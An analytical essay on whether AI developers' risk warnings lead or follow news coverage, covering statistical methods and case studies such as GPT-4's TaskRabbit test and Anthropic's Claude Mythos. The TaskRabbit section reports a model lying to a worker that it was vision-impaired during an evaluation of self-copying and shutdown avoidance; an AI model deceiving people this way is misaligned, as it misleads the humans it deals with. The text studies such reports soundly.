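Politics had a limited effect on the headlines when a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in August. The Stochastic Parrot's *Judge rules Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting unlawful; headlines split on who did it* (2026) compared headlines from 16 outlets, 12 of which began with the judge. The conservative New York Post copied the first sentence of Reuters's report, changing only "U.S." to "US". The newspaper's politics may have influenced its decision to run the story, but not the wording of that sentence. The comparison is small, and the site discloses that an AI system produced it with help from one of Anthropic's models.

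The dispute is also a difficult test of the view because the politics did not come only from the outlets. Trump had labelled Anthropic left-wing before many of these articles appeared, and conservative journalists may have been following him. Ari Abelson, who runs a company that detects AI-generated content, said in Salon's *Why AI chatbots are getting more political* (2026) that Anthropic had taken positions likely to please educated professionals, who lean Democratic. If so, Anthropic helped determine which outlets would be sympathetic.

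### Politics and other explanations

Some researchers find less disagreement between left and right. The six-country study cites work by Roe and Perkins, who found no strong polarisation in British headlines about AI and ChatGPT. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) argues that Fox News and the New York Times both describe AI in a fearful, even paranoid way. The essay interprets the coverage but does not measure how much fear each outlet expresses. Two outlets can also be equally fearful about different things.

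Outlets on the left and right can cover the same warning but treat it differently. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and made dire predictions about AI, Time, NBC News and Fox all covered the story. The Daily Wire, a right-wing site, complained that the Wall Street Journal waited until its tenth paragraph to mention the researcher's short time at the company. Politics did little to stop this warning from spreading, but it may have influenced how seriously outlets took it. Even that is uncertain, because a journalist of any politics might ask how long a whistleblower had worked at the company.

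An outlet's general habits can also be mistaken for an attitude to AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the lesson each article implied, such as "be cautious" or "innovation brings progress", and whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative. North American articles about AI were the most cautionary. To see whether AI was the reason, Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles from their search that were mainly about other subjects.

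North American outlets were more negative than those elsewhere, both about AI and about other subjects. The study's model predicted a negative tone for 33.1% of North American articles about AI and 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects. In the other regions, the figures were 13–15% and 15–25%. Taking tone into account reduced the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and elsewhere from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Some of that reduction would have occurred anyway, because a story with a cautionary lesson is likely to have a negative tone. Still, most of the apparent North American anxiety about AI may reflect the generally more negative tone of North American news.

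The same could be true of partisan outlets. A site that finds left-wing bias in universities, films and schools will probably find it in chatbots too. The site's politics would still shape its coverage of AI, but not through a considered position on AI risk. The studies of left-wing and right-wing outlets described here covered only articles about AI, so they cannot distinguish such a position from an outlet's general habits of coverage.

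They also cannot show how much developers influence either side. Suppose that an outlet's coverage of a danger depends on its usual interest in the subject and on what developers have recently published:

coverage = usual interest + b × developers' warnings

Here b is the effect of the warnings. If it is the same for every outlet, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one outlet's coverage from another's on the same date. For example, a left-wing outlet might normally devote 37% of its AI articles to economic harm and a right-wing one 26%. If a developer's warning about jobs raises both by five percentage points, to 42% and 31%, the gap is still 11 points. A researcher who saw only the gap would attribute all of it to politics and miss the developer's effect.

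The effect might instead be weaker on one side. If the right-wing outlet rose only to 27%, the gap would widen to 15 points, but a single comparison could not show that the warning caused the change. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same outlets' coverage before and after a developer's announcement, such as the release of a new GPT model.

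## Whether developers speak first or follow the news

To compare coverage before and after an announcement, researchers need dated records of what developers published and what the press wrote. Developers' warnings should increase before news about AI risk does if developers lead, and after it if they follow. This order does not prove that one caused the other, since a new law can prompt both company blog posts and news stories. But it rules out some explanations, and a standard statistical test exists for it.

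### Building the two records

The record of developers' communications has to include texts that no journalist used, as Wetts's collection of climate press releases does. OpenAI's website is a convenient start, but the 424 articles that Wilfley and colleagues collected from it span almost ten years. That is fewer than one a week, so many weeks would have none. A fuller record would add system cards, threat reports, essays and posts by other developers. It should count interviews separately, since journalists help to shape them.

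*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) offers a usable way to measure news coverage of AI risk, although the paper is about share prices. Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term from a list about AI and at least one from a list about risk. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022. Anyone with access to the archive can repeat the method, but an article can contain both kinds of term without being about AI risk.

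Two features of Shen's data would make timing hard to test. Each article's timestamp is its displayed update time, so a story that the Journal published on Monday and corrected on Wednesday could count as Wednesday's. Shen also sorted the articles' topics into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, but only four produced a usable series: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The category for AI safety failures was not among them, so these series could not show whether Amodei's warnings about hostile AI systems changed the Journal's coverage.

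Researchers then have to classify both records by the same rules. This is hard with developers' texts. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI's web articles blend safety engineering, governance, security and transparency into one broad subject. Software can classify the texts, but someone has to check the results. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried the language model Gemma on their Swedish opinion pieces, found its classification of risk unreliable and used human readers instead.

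The last step is to measure, for each week, how many texts developers published about AI risk and what share of news stories were about it. Both series grew after 2022, and any two growing series will appear related even if neither affects the other. Researchers usually avoid this by analysing the change from one week to the next.

### The Granger test

The usual test, named after the economist Clive Granger, checks whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*). Last week's coverage of AI risk is a good guide to this week's, so developers' texts count as leading the news only if they improve on that prediction.

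Researchers fit two equations. The restricted one predicts this week's news from the news of the previous two weeks:

news this week = a + b₁ × news last week + b₂ × news two weeks ago

The unrestricted one adds the developers' texts from the same two weeks:

news this week = a + b₁ × news last week + b₂ × news two weeks ago + c₁ × developers last week + c₂ × developers two weeks ago

The second equation will always fit at least as well, because it has more terms. The F statistic measures whether it fits better by more than chance would explain:

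F = ((RSSr − RSSu)/q) / (RSSu/(T − k))

RSS is the residual sum of squares, which researchers get by subtracting the predicted value from the actual value in each week, squaring the differences and adding them up. A smaller number means better predictions. RSSr belongs to the restricted equation and RSSu to the unrestricted one. The unrestricted equation adds q terms, here two. T is the number of weeks the equations predict, and k is the number of coefficients in the unrestricted equation, here five (a, b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂). The top of the fraction is the improvement per added term, and the bottom is the remaining error, adjusted for the number of coefficients.

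In an invented example with two years of weekly data (T = 104), the restricted equation leaves an error of 520 and the unrestricted one 468. Then F = ((520 − 468)/2) / (468/99) = 26/4.73, or about 5.5. If developers' texts had no predictive value, F would exceed about 3.1 only 5% of the time with this many weeks and terms, and it would reach 5.5 about once in 200 tries. The result is therefore statistically significant, and a researcher might conclude that developers lead the press.

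Suppose the researcher adds a third series, a weekly count of outside events such as court rulings, parliamentary votes and major accidents. Including it in both equations raises k to six.

| Invented example | Without outside events | With outside events |
|---|---|---|
| RSSr | 520 | 430 |
| RSSu | 468 | 421 |
| q | 2 | 2 |
| k | 5 | 6 |
| F | 5.5 | 1.05 |

Adding the events improves both predictions considerably, and the developers' texts then add very little. F falls to ((430 − 421)/2) / (421/98), or about 1.05, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. In this example, the apparent lead came mostly from events that developers commented on slightly sooner than journalists did. When a vote in parliament prompts both a company's statement and a newspaper's long article, a company with a prepared statement can easily publish a day or two earlier.

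Such events do matter in real coverage. Shen found that the articles behind the peaks in the Journal's misinformation series were mainly about policy, including the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws. If a test left out these events, developers could get credit for coverage that legislators had caused.

But Shen's list also includes technology companies' voluntary safety commitments, which were both a government initiative and a message from developers. If a researcher counts them as an outside event, the test leaves out some of the developers' influence, but counting them as developers' texts attributes the government's work to the companies. The same problem arises with any event that developers helped to bring about, so the result depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

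### Running the test in reverse

The researcher should then swap the two series and check whether past news predicts developers' texts. For example, a newspaper might report that a chatbot had harmed a teenager, and the company might publish a post on child safety the following week. If only the first test gives a significant result, the evidence suggests that developers lead the press. If only the reversed test does, developers seem to be responding to the press. Both tests can also give significant results, as they might if a company's warning leads to critical articles and the company then answers its critics.

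Researchers often estimate both directions of influence together using a vector autoregression. *Agenda Setting Dynamics during COVID 19* applied this model to social media posts and online news in Latvia during the first wave of the pandemic. It found more support for news sites influencing social media than for the reverse. A study that tested only whether social media led the news would have missed the stronger relationship. The result concerns the public's posts about a health emergency, so it doesn't indicate which way influence runs between AI developers and the press.

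Even if the data clearly show that press coverage comes before developers' communications, or the reverse, the first may not cause the second. Christmas card sales, for example, reliably rise before Christmas but do not cause it. Reporters likewise preview product launches they know are coming, so this coverage would appear to lead the launch in the data.

Weekly data also miss fast reactions, such as the spread of the Astra story. Daily or hourly data would capture them, but would include even more periods in which developers published nothing.

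The test also needs many observations. Prasad and colleagues propose a method for when researchers have only one pair of event sequences, such as a series of faults in each of two parts of a telephone network. They replace the events with arbitrary symbols and use a language model to estimate how probable the sequences are if the first caused the second, and if the reverse is true. They then choose the direction that makes the sequences more probable. They tested this on artificial data and records from computer systems, not on news. The method also assumes that one sequence caused the other, so it could not detect that a new law had caused both sequences.

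### Three OpenAI releases

Paluch's master's thesis in psychology at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), examines American coverage around three OpenAI releases. Paluch preregistered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and methods before running the main analyses. This makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives an interesting result.

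The sample contained 14,752 news and magazine articles from 14 outlets. Paluch used AllSides ratings to class 4,094 as coming from left-leaning outlets, 3,518 from centrist ones and 7,140 from right-leaning ones. Software counted words on fixed lists to give each article two scores, one for how positive or negative its tone was and another, called foresight, that compared positive and negative language about the future.

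Over the seven years, tone became slightly more negative, by 0.031 standard deviations a year, and foresight slightly more positive, by 0.026. (A standard deviation measures how much articles typically differ from the average.) Tone declined by similar amounts across the political spectrum. Centrist outlets accounted for most of the rise in foresight.

For each release, Paluch fitted one trend line to the 30 days before it and another to the 30 days after, then compared their slopes. The table shows how much the slope for tone changed, in standard deviations per day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

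| Release | All outlets | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 11, 2018) | −0.020 | −0.033 | −0.258* | −0.012* |
| GPT-3 (May 28, 2020) | −0.044* | −0.042* | +0.027 | −0.046* |
| ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | −0.015 | +0.018* | +0.010* | −0.034* |

Across all outlets, only GPT-3 had a detectable effect on tone. No release changed the trend in foresight. Paluch had predicted that ChatGPT would have a larger effect than the two earlier models, because the public could use it immediately, but found no overall difference.

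After ChatGPT's release, the trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones, so the average for all outlets hid opposite reactions to the same product. GPT-1 and GPT-3 had produced no detectable difference between left and right. This fits the view that an outlet's politics affects how it describes AI, and the before-and-after comparison is better evidence for that view than coverage from a single point in time.

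But some of the estimates are hard to believe. A change of −0.258 a day among centrist outlets would put their tone almost eight standard deviations below its earlier trend after 30 days. Paluch's centrist sample averages only about 42 articles a month, so a few unusual ones could greatly change the estimated trend. The estimates for right-leaning outlets also have much smaller margins of error than those for all outlets together, despite being based on fewer articles. This is unusual and may mean that the model overstates the certainty of the political differences.

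GPT-3 is another strange exception. OpenAI released it in a technical paper that few general readers noticed, three days after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. In the following weeks, protests spread across the country, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition. Those events seem more likely than the paper to have made articles about artificial intelligence darker. Comparing coverage from the 30 days before and after a release can easily pick up the effects of other events.

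The releases may still have affected the press despite the mostly null results. Paluch tested for a change in slope, so a sudden jump in tone that then stayed level would not count. A month may also be too long a period, since a typical big news story in 2018 lasted about seven days, according to a report Paluch cites. The thesis also did not test whether the number of articles rose after each release, which is the effect a product launch would be most likely to have.

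Paluch's search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that used only "AI", "ChatGPT" or "large language model". Such articles probably became more common after November 2022. Paluch acknowledges that missing them could weaken the estimated effect of ChatGPT, but did not repeat the analysis with other search terms.

The most important limit of Paluch's thesis as evidence of developers' influence is that it studied releases, not messages about risk. GPT-2, which falls within the same period, would have been a better test case. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse, so the announcement was also a warning. The preregistration listed a comparison of anticipation with fear, which is closer to AI risk than general tone, but the thesis reports no results for it.

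### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

The amount of coverage did change dramatically after ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. They covered the six months before the release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, an increase of more than six times. (The paper's abstract describes the increase as tenfold.)

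Ryazanov and colleagues also used software to label the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is the type of situation that a word brings to mind, which is narrower than a frame in communication research. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and a topic. The team compared how often frames related to danger, deception, weapons and crime appeared.

After the release, the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the average number of AI mentions per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8. More mentions create more chances for danger-related words to appear nearby. If the chance per mention had stayed the same, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share to roughly 47%.

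Other measures give better evidence of a change. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames in these sentences, a share that does not depend on article length. The warning frame became three times as common. Two people also read 200 sentences with danger-related frames from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other gave 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from concrete dangers such as fraud, but vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled.

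Ryazanov and colleagues say their study does not establish that ChatGPT caused the changes in language. The mix of outlets also changed, so some of the shift may reflect which outlets were writing about AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew about tenfold. The researchers found articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth in coverage.

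A single date also cannot separate the effects of later events, such as the release of GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, both in March 2023. Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention turned to long-term risks and human extinction after the letter, but in their own sample of Swedish opinion pieces, the emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards. Weekly data would help show whether the language of danger increased in December 2022, when people first tried ChatGPT, or in April 2023, when they were arguing about a pause.

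The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed their joint statement on extinction on May 30, 2023, one day before the dataset ended, so the developers' best-known collective warning came too late to explain the change. Individual executives had warned of danger earlier, but the frames do not identify who was speaking. In 18% of the warnings, the description of the speaker contained the term "AI", which could refer to a company, an independent expert or a chatbot.

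ChatGPT is the only likely cause of the sudden growth in coverage at the end of November 2022. In that sense a developer led the press, and much of the new coverage concerned dangers. But the developer did this by releasing a product, so the increase is not evidence that journalists would have responded the same way to a blog post about risk.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have compared developers' texts with news about AI risk over time to test which changes first. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. Two of the studies it reviews examined only news. Fast and Horvitz followed 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, and Gilardi and co-authors measured the volume and sentiment of AI news and identified narratives such as existential risk and immediate societal risk. Yan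 and Kroon did test timing, but for large companies in general.

A direct test could combine two existing datasets. Wilfley and colleagues have a dated collection of OpenAI's articles, and Shen has a dated series of AI-risk stories that overlaps with it by more than nine years. The test would cover only one developer's website and one newspaper.

Until someone runs such a test, there is no direct statistical support for the claim that developers' warnings drive coverage of AI risk, or for the claim that developers merely follow the news. Cases such as Astra show that a developer can prompt a burst of stories, but not how often this happens or whether the press would otherwise have written about a different AI danger that week.

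### Leaks, embargoes and experiments

Because a longer series would not solve the problem of shared events, researchers would do better to find cases where something other than the news determined when a developer's message became public.

In one such case, a configuration error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files in March 2026, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. Two security researchers found the files, which included a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software weaknesses faster than defenders could respond. After Fortune reviewed the files and told Anthropic about them on March 26, the company closed off access and confirmed that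 the model existed.

Anthropic wrote the warning but did not choose when it became public, so it could not have timed it to follow a cyberattack or coincide with a debate in Congress. If coverage of AI-assisted hacking rose in the following days, it is less likely than with an ordinary announcement that some other event prompted both the warning and the coverage.

Researchers could strengthen the comparison by also tracking coverage of an AI danger that the draft did not discuss. Suppose that stories about AI-assisted hacking rose from 2% of an outlet's AI coverage to 6% in the week after the leak, while stories about copyright rose from 3% to 3.5%. The difference between the two increases, 3.5 percentage points, would estimate the leak's effect, assuming that both subjects would have grown by the same amount without the leak.

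Leaks are also hard to interpret. A company that warns about cybersecurity and then exposes its own files makes an amusing story, as Techzine noted, so journalists may have covered the mistake more than the danger. Anthropic also quickly issued a statement, which mixed a planned message with the unplanned one. Researchers would need to study several leaks rather than one, including leaks that attracted no attention.

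Embargoes offer more cases. Under an embargo, reporters receive material early and agree not to publish until a set time. Suppose a developer gives a system card to six outlets on Monday for publication at 6 p.m. on Wednesday. If all six publish detailed stories within minutes of the deadline, coincidence cannot explain the timing. Researchers could then follow other outlets hour by hour to see whether their stories drew on the card or on the first six articles. This would separate the developer's direct influence from outlets' influence on each other. But developers choose who gets early access, and they may choose outlets that would have covered the subject anyway.

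The strongest design is an experiment, and health researchers have shown that one is possible with real press releases. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which they suggested changes to releases before publication. Some suggestions matched the headline to the evidence, and others added a statement about whether the research could show cause and effect. After exclusions, the trial had 312 releases in four groups of 64 to 89.

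Press officers could refuse the suggested changes. They accepted 66 of the 111 suggestions to add a statement about causality, and some releases already contained one. The random groups therefore differed less than intended, and comparing them showed no effect on the news. *Claims of causality in health news* also compares releases by their final wording, and reports that 20% of news stories included such a statement when the release did, and almost none when it did not. This second comparison was not randomized, because press officers' choices determined which releases carried the statement.

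An AI developer could run a simpler version by preparing 40 non-urgent posts about risk, publishing each in a randomly chosen week, and letting outside researchers count the coverage. Because the weeks would be chosen at random, not in response to the news, any consistent rise in coverage in the weeks after publication would be the posts' effect. The developer would need to commit in advance to releasing the results, since it might not want to publish evidence that its warnings steer the press or go unnoticed.

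## Whether developers' framing survives in the news

Even if randomly timed posts increased coverage of a danger, journalists might describe it in terms the developer never used, or repeat the developer's account of the danger but leave out the proposed remedy. Comparing a warning with later articles, detail by detail, shows which parts journalists kept. Four prominent warnings from 2023 to 2026 are documented well enough to try this.

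### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, includes a few lines about GPT-4 lying to a person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested early versions of the model to see whether they could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In OpenAI's account of one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. It asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The account ends with the worker providing the answer.

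OpenAI presented this as an illustration of one task. The overall result was reassuring, since ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves, although OpenAI cautioned that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model. Journalists found the episode deep in a document dozens of pages long. The card's abstract, which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), does not mention it.

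*The TaskRabbit example*, which the Alignment Research Center's testers published because the excerpt drew more attention than they expected, gives a much fuller account. The researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250. The model had no working web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page to it.

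The worker opened the account without difficulty. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one and asked about robots only after the site presented a second. After the model lied, the worker solved the second, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model returned to enter the answer. The researcher then ended the test.

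Vice published one of the early news reports, *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on the American talk show Morning Joe in autumn 2024. The table compares the four versions.

| Detail | ARC | System card | Vice | Harari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers told the model to hire someone | Yes | Partly: hiring people is on a list of tested tasks | Partly: describes a test | No: hiring is the model's idea |
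| Researchers supplied the account, name and card | Yes | No | No | No |
| A researcher ran the browser and gave a hint | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model lied about being a robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The last CAPTCHA expired | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model was ineffective at copying itself | Not covered | Yes | Yes | No |

Vice warned that some details of the experiment were unclear, and it included the finding that the model was ineffective. But it also wrote that GPT-4 had hired the worker by claiming to be vision-impaired, although the worker had already been working for some time by then. Futurism, in an article quoted on the web page *No, I'm not a robot*, called the episode a terrifying example of an algorithm "being able to escape human control". ARC had tested for a similar ability and found the model poor at it.

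In another news report, archived by the AI Incident Database, researchers asked GPT-4 to pass a CAPTCHA test, and the program hired a freelancer to do it. This version changes the task and makes hiring a person look like a plan the model devised. Harari's version contains the same change. He may have picked it up from the press or misread the system card in the same way.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compared Harari's story with ARC's transcript and called the story wildly misleading. The essay blames OpenAI for leaving the human prompts and interventions out of its system card. This criticism is largely fair, but the essay exaggerates in describing Harari's version as nearly identical to OpenAI's. OpenAI listed the use of TaskRabbit among the tasks ARC had tested, so a careful reader could tell that the model had not thought of it unprompted.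 Quanta also corrected its description of how the humans intervened, but the corrected text still attributes ARC's instructions to OpenAI's researchers.

GPT-4 still lies to the worker in the transcript. Nobody told it to deny being a robot, although the false name gave it a human identity to protect. Quanta argues that a vision impairment was simply a statistically likely excuse. That explains how the model produced the lie, but the worker still received a false answer. OpenAI's evidence therefore shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but not that it schemed to hire a person on its own. That idea came partly from OpenAI's omissions and partly from the retellings.

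### The extinction statement

The extinction statement of May 2023 was 22 words long, so journalists had far less to omit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it along with hundreds of researchers.

The statement did not identify a culprit or propose a law. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept it short because they did not agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the non-profit's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. This incomplete framing left journalists and critics free to decide who was to blame and what should be done.

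The wording began to change before journalists reported it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compared the size of the dangers rather than how urgently governments should act, as the statement had. Someone could think both problems deserve global attention without considering them equally large. The release also quoted Hendrycks on more immediate risks, such as misinformation and malicious use, which the statement had covered only with the phrase "other societal-scale risks", if at all.

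News headlines kept the word "extinction" but attributed the warning to different groups. The press release had credited "top AI scientists". The BBC's headline was *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, and the New York Times's was *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Each description fit some of the signatories. But readers may trust a warning from scientists more, and a warning from industry leaders raises the question of why they are still building the technology.

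Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused the industry of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which has covered threats to civilisation since 1945, cited her post in its report on the statement, so its readers saw the warning and an attack on the motives behind it in the same article. The Bulletin was a sympathetic outlet. Its editor, John Mecklin, told CJR that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously.

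CNN's media newsletter made the opposite complaint. It said that news organisations had treated the letter, like earlier warnings, as "just another headline", and that some major ones had left it off their homepages. It compared this with the press's slow start on COVID-19. The newsletter gave no count of homepages or articles, so the complaint is a media reporter's impression, but it is consistent with Allaham and colleagues' finding that existential risk made up a small share of AI coverage.

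CNN fully accepted the warning but also added to it, describing the signatories as pleading with policymakers for guardrails and basic regulation. Altman had recently asked Congress to regulate AI, but the statement's organisers had deliberately left out requests for particular policies.

The case is also weaker evidence of developers' influence than it first appears, because a non-profit wrote the sentence and sent out the press release. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, and the headlines about industry leaders suggest that their names were a large part of why it made the news.

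### Claude Mythos

Anthropic supplied a much more complete frame in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7. The leak in March had already revealed that Claude Mythos existed, but this was Anthropic's first chance to choose how to present the model. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

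Anthropic warned that other models would soon have the same abilities and might reach people who would misuse them. It therefore withheld the model from general release and let defenders use it first. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI.

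Outsiders could immediately check Anthropic's examples, but not its total of "thousands" of flaws. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that developers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It could not safely describe unfixed flaws, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hid the details but would let it prove later what it had known in April.

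The next day, The Hacker News dropped this distinction in its headline, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Finds Thousands of Zero-Day Flaws Across Major Systems* (2026), which presented the total as an established fact. A zero-day flaw is one that a program's makers do not yet know about. The article itself attributed the claims to Anthropic. The developer's wording therefore survived almost intact in the headline, the part of the article that most people see.

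Other writers added dangers that Anthropic had not raised. In a New York Times column, Thomas Friedman worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. Anthropic had mentioned power grids among the systems that depend on software, but the attackers it named were states such as Russia and China. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Friedman's column in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

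Marcus wrote that "we were played" and made three arguments against the announcement itself. He said that Anthropic had tested the model on a target with sandboxing turned off, which removed the isolation that normally limits what an attacker can do. He also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security, but not that the threat was immediate.

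In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar argument from Anthropic's own figures. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6. Newport called this solid incremental progress. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. From these figures alone, a journalist could honestly describe the gain as either modest or dramatic.

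Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, accepted most of Anthropic's account of the danger but rejected its remedy of withholding the model. Anthropic had presented this decision as responsible, but they used it as evidence that a private company had too much power. They argued that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws should not be under the sole control of the company that made it, however good its intentions. Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed the launch as "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, though OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own.

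Outside tests then gave journalists results to report as well as opinions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of exercise. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

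The other exercise was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation involving an industrial control system. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

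These results support parts of both accounts. Marcus was right that easy conditions limited what anyone could infer about an immediate threat, and the institute's testers wrote much the same about their own networks. His argument that the model was only incrementally better has less support. In the institute's May tests, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second, previously unsolved, in three of ten, according to Shah's (2026) report for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

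The institute had also estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Progress therefore looks less incremental, but Mythos seems less exceptional because a competitor had made a similar jump. Anthropic had predicted in April that other models would soon have these abilities.

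Simulations could not verify Anthropic's count of flaws in real software, but the tests did change the coverage. Help Net Security's headline, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, included both halves of the institute's findings. Shah reported the test scores as facts but attributed to Anthropic the idea that Mythos was too powerful for general release. With evidence from another organisation, journalists could do more than repeat the company's claims or quote a sceptic.

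In April, Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted to release models of Mythos's class to the public, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous uses. It released one, Claude Fable 5, in June. The short version of the April story, that Mythos was too dangerous to release, left out this condition, so a reader who remembered only that version could easily have seen the June launch as a reversal.

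People's descriptions of the danger also changed with their interests, according to flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a blog post about the weeks that followed. It says the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and both models became unavailable to customers that evening. Two days later, a lobby group asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the models were nothing special. The blogger writes that many of the same people had argued the opposite in April, in a Cloud Security Alliance report on preparing for Mythos. The blogger had been sceptical of the danger from the start and is hardly neutral. But if the account is right, some of the experts reporters might have called for an independent view reversed their position within ten weeks, for reasons that had little to do with the model.

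### The warnings of September 2026

By September 2026, journalists were reporting warnings from several people connected with Anthropic, whose roles differed widely. The company published a threat report, and its chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk.

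All of these could appear under a headline about Anthropic and the end of humanity, but they differ in who they blame. Amodei's January essay had placed most of the blame outside Anthropic, whereas Coxon directly blamed the leading developers, including Anthropic, his former employer. A researcher who attributed every extinction story that month to Anthropic's messaging would mistake Coxon's accusation against the company for the company's own framing.

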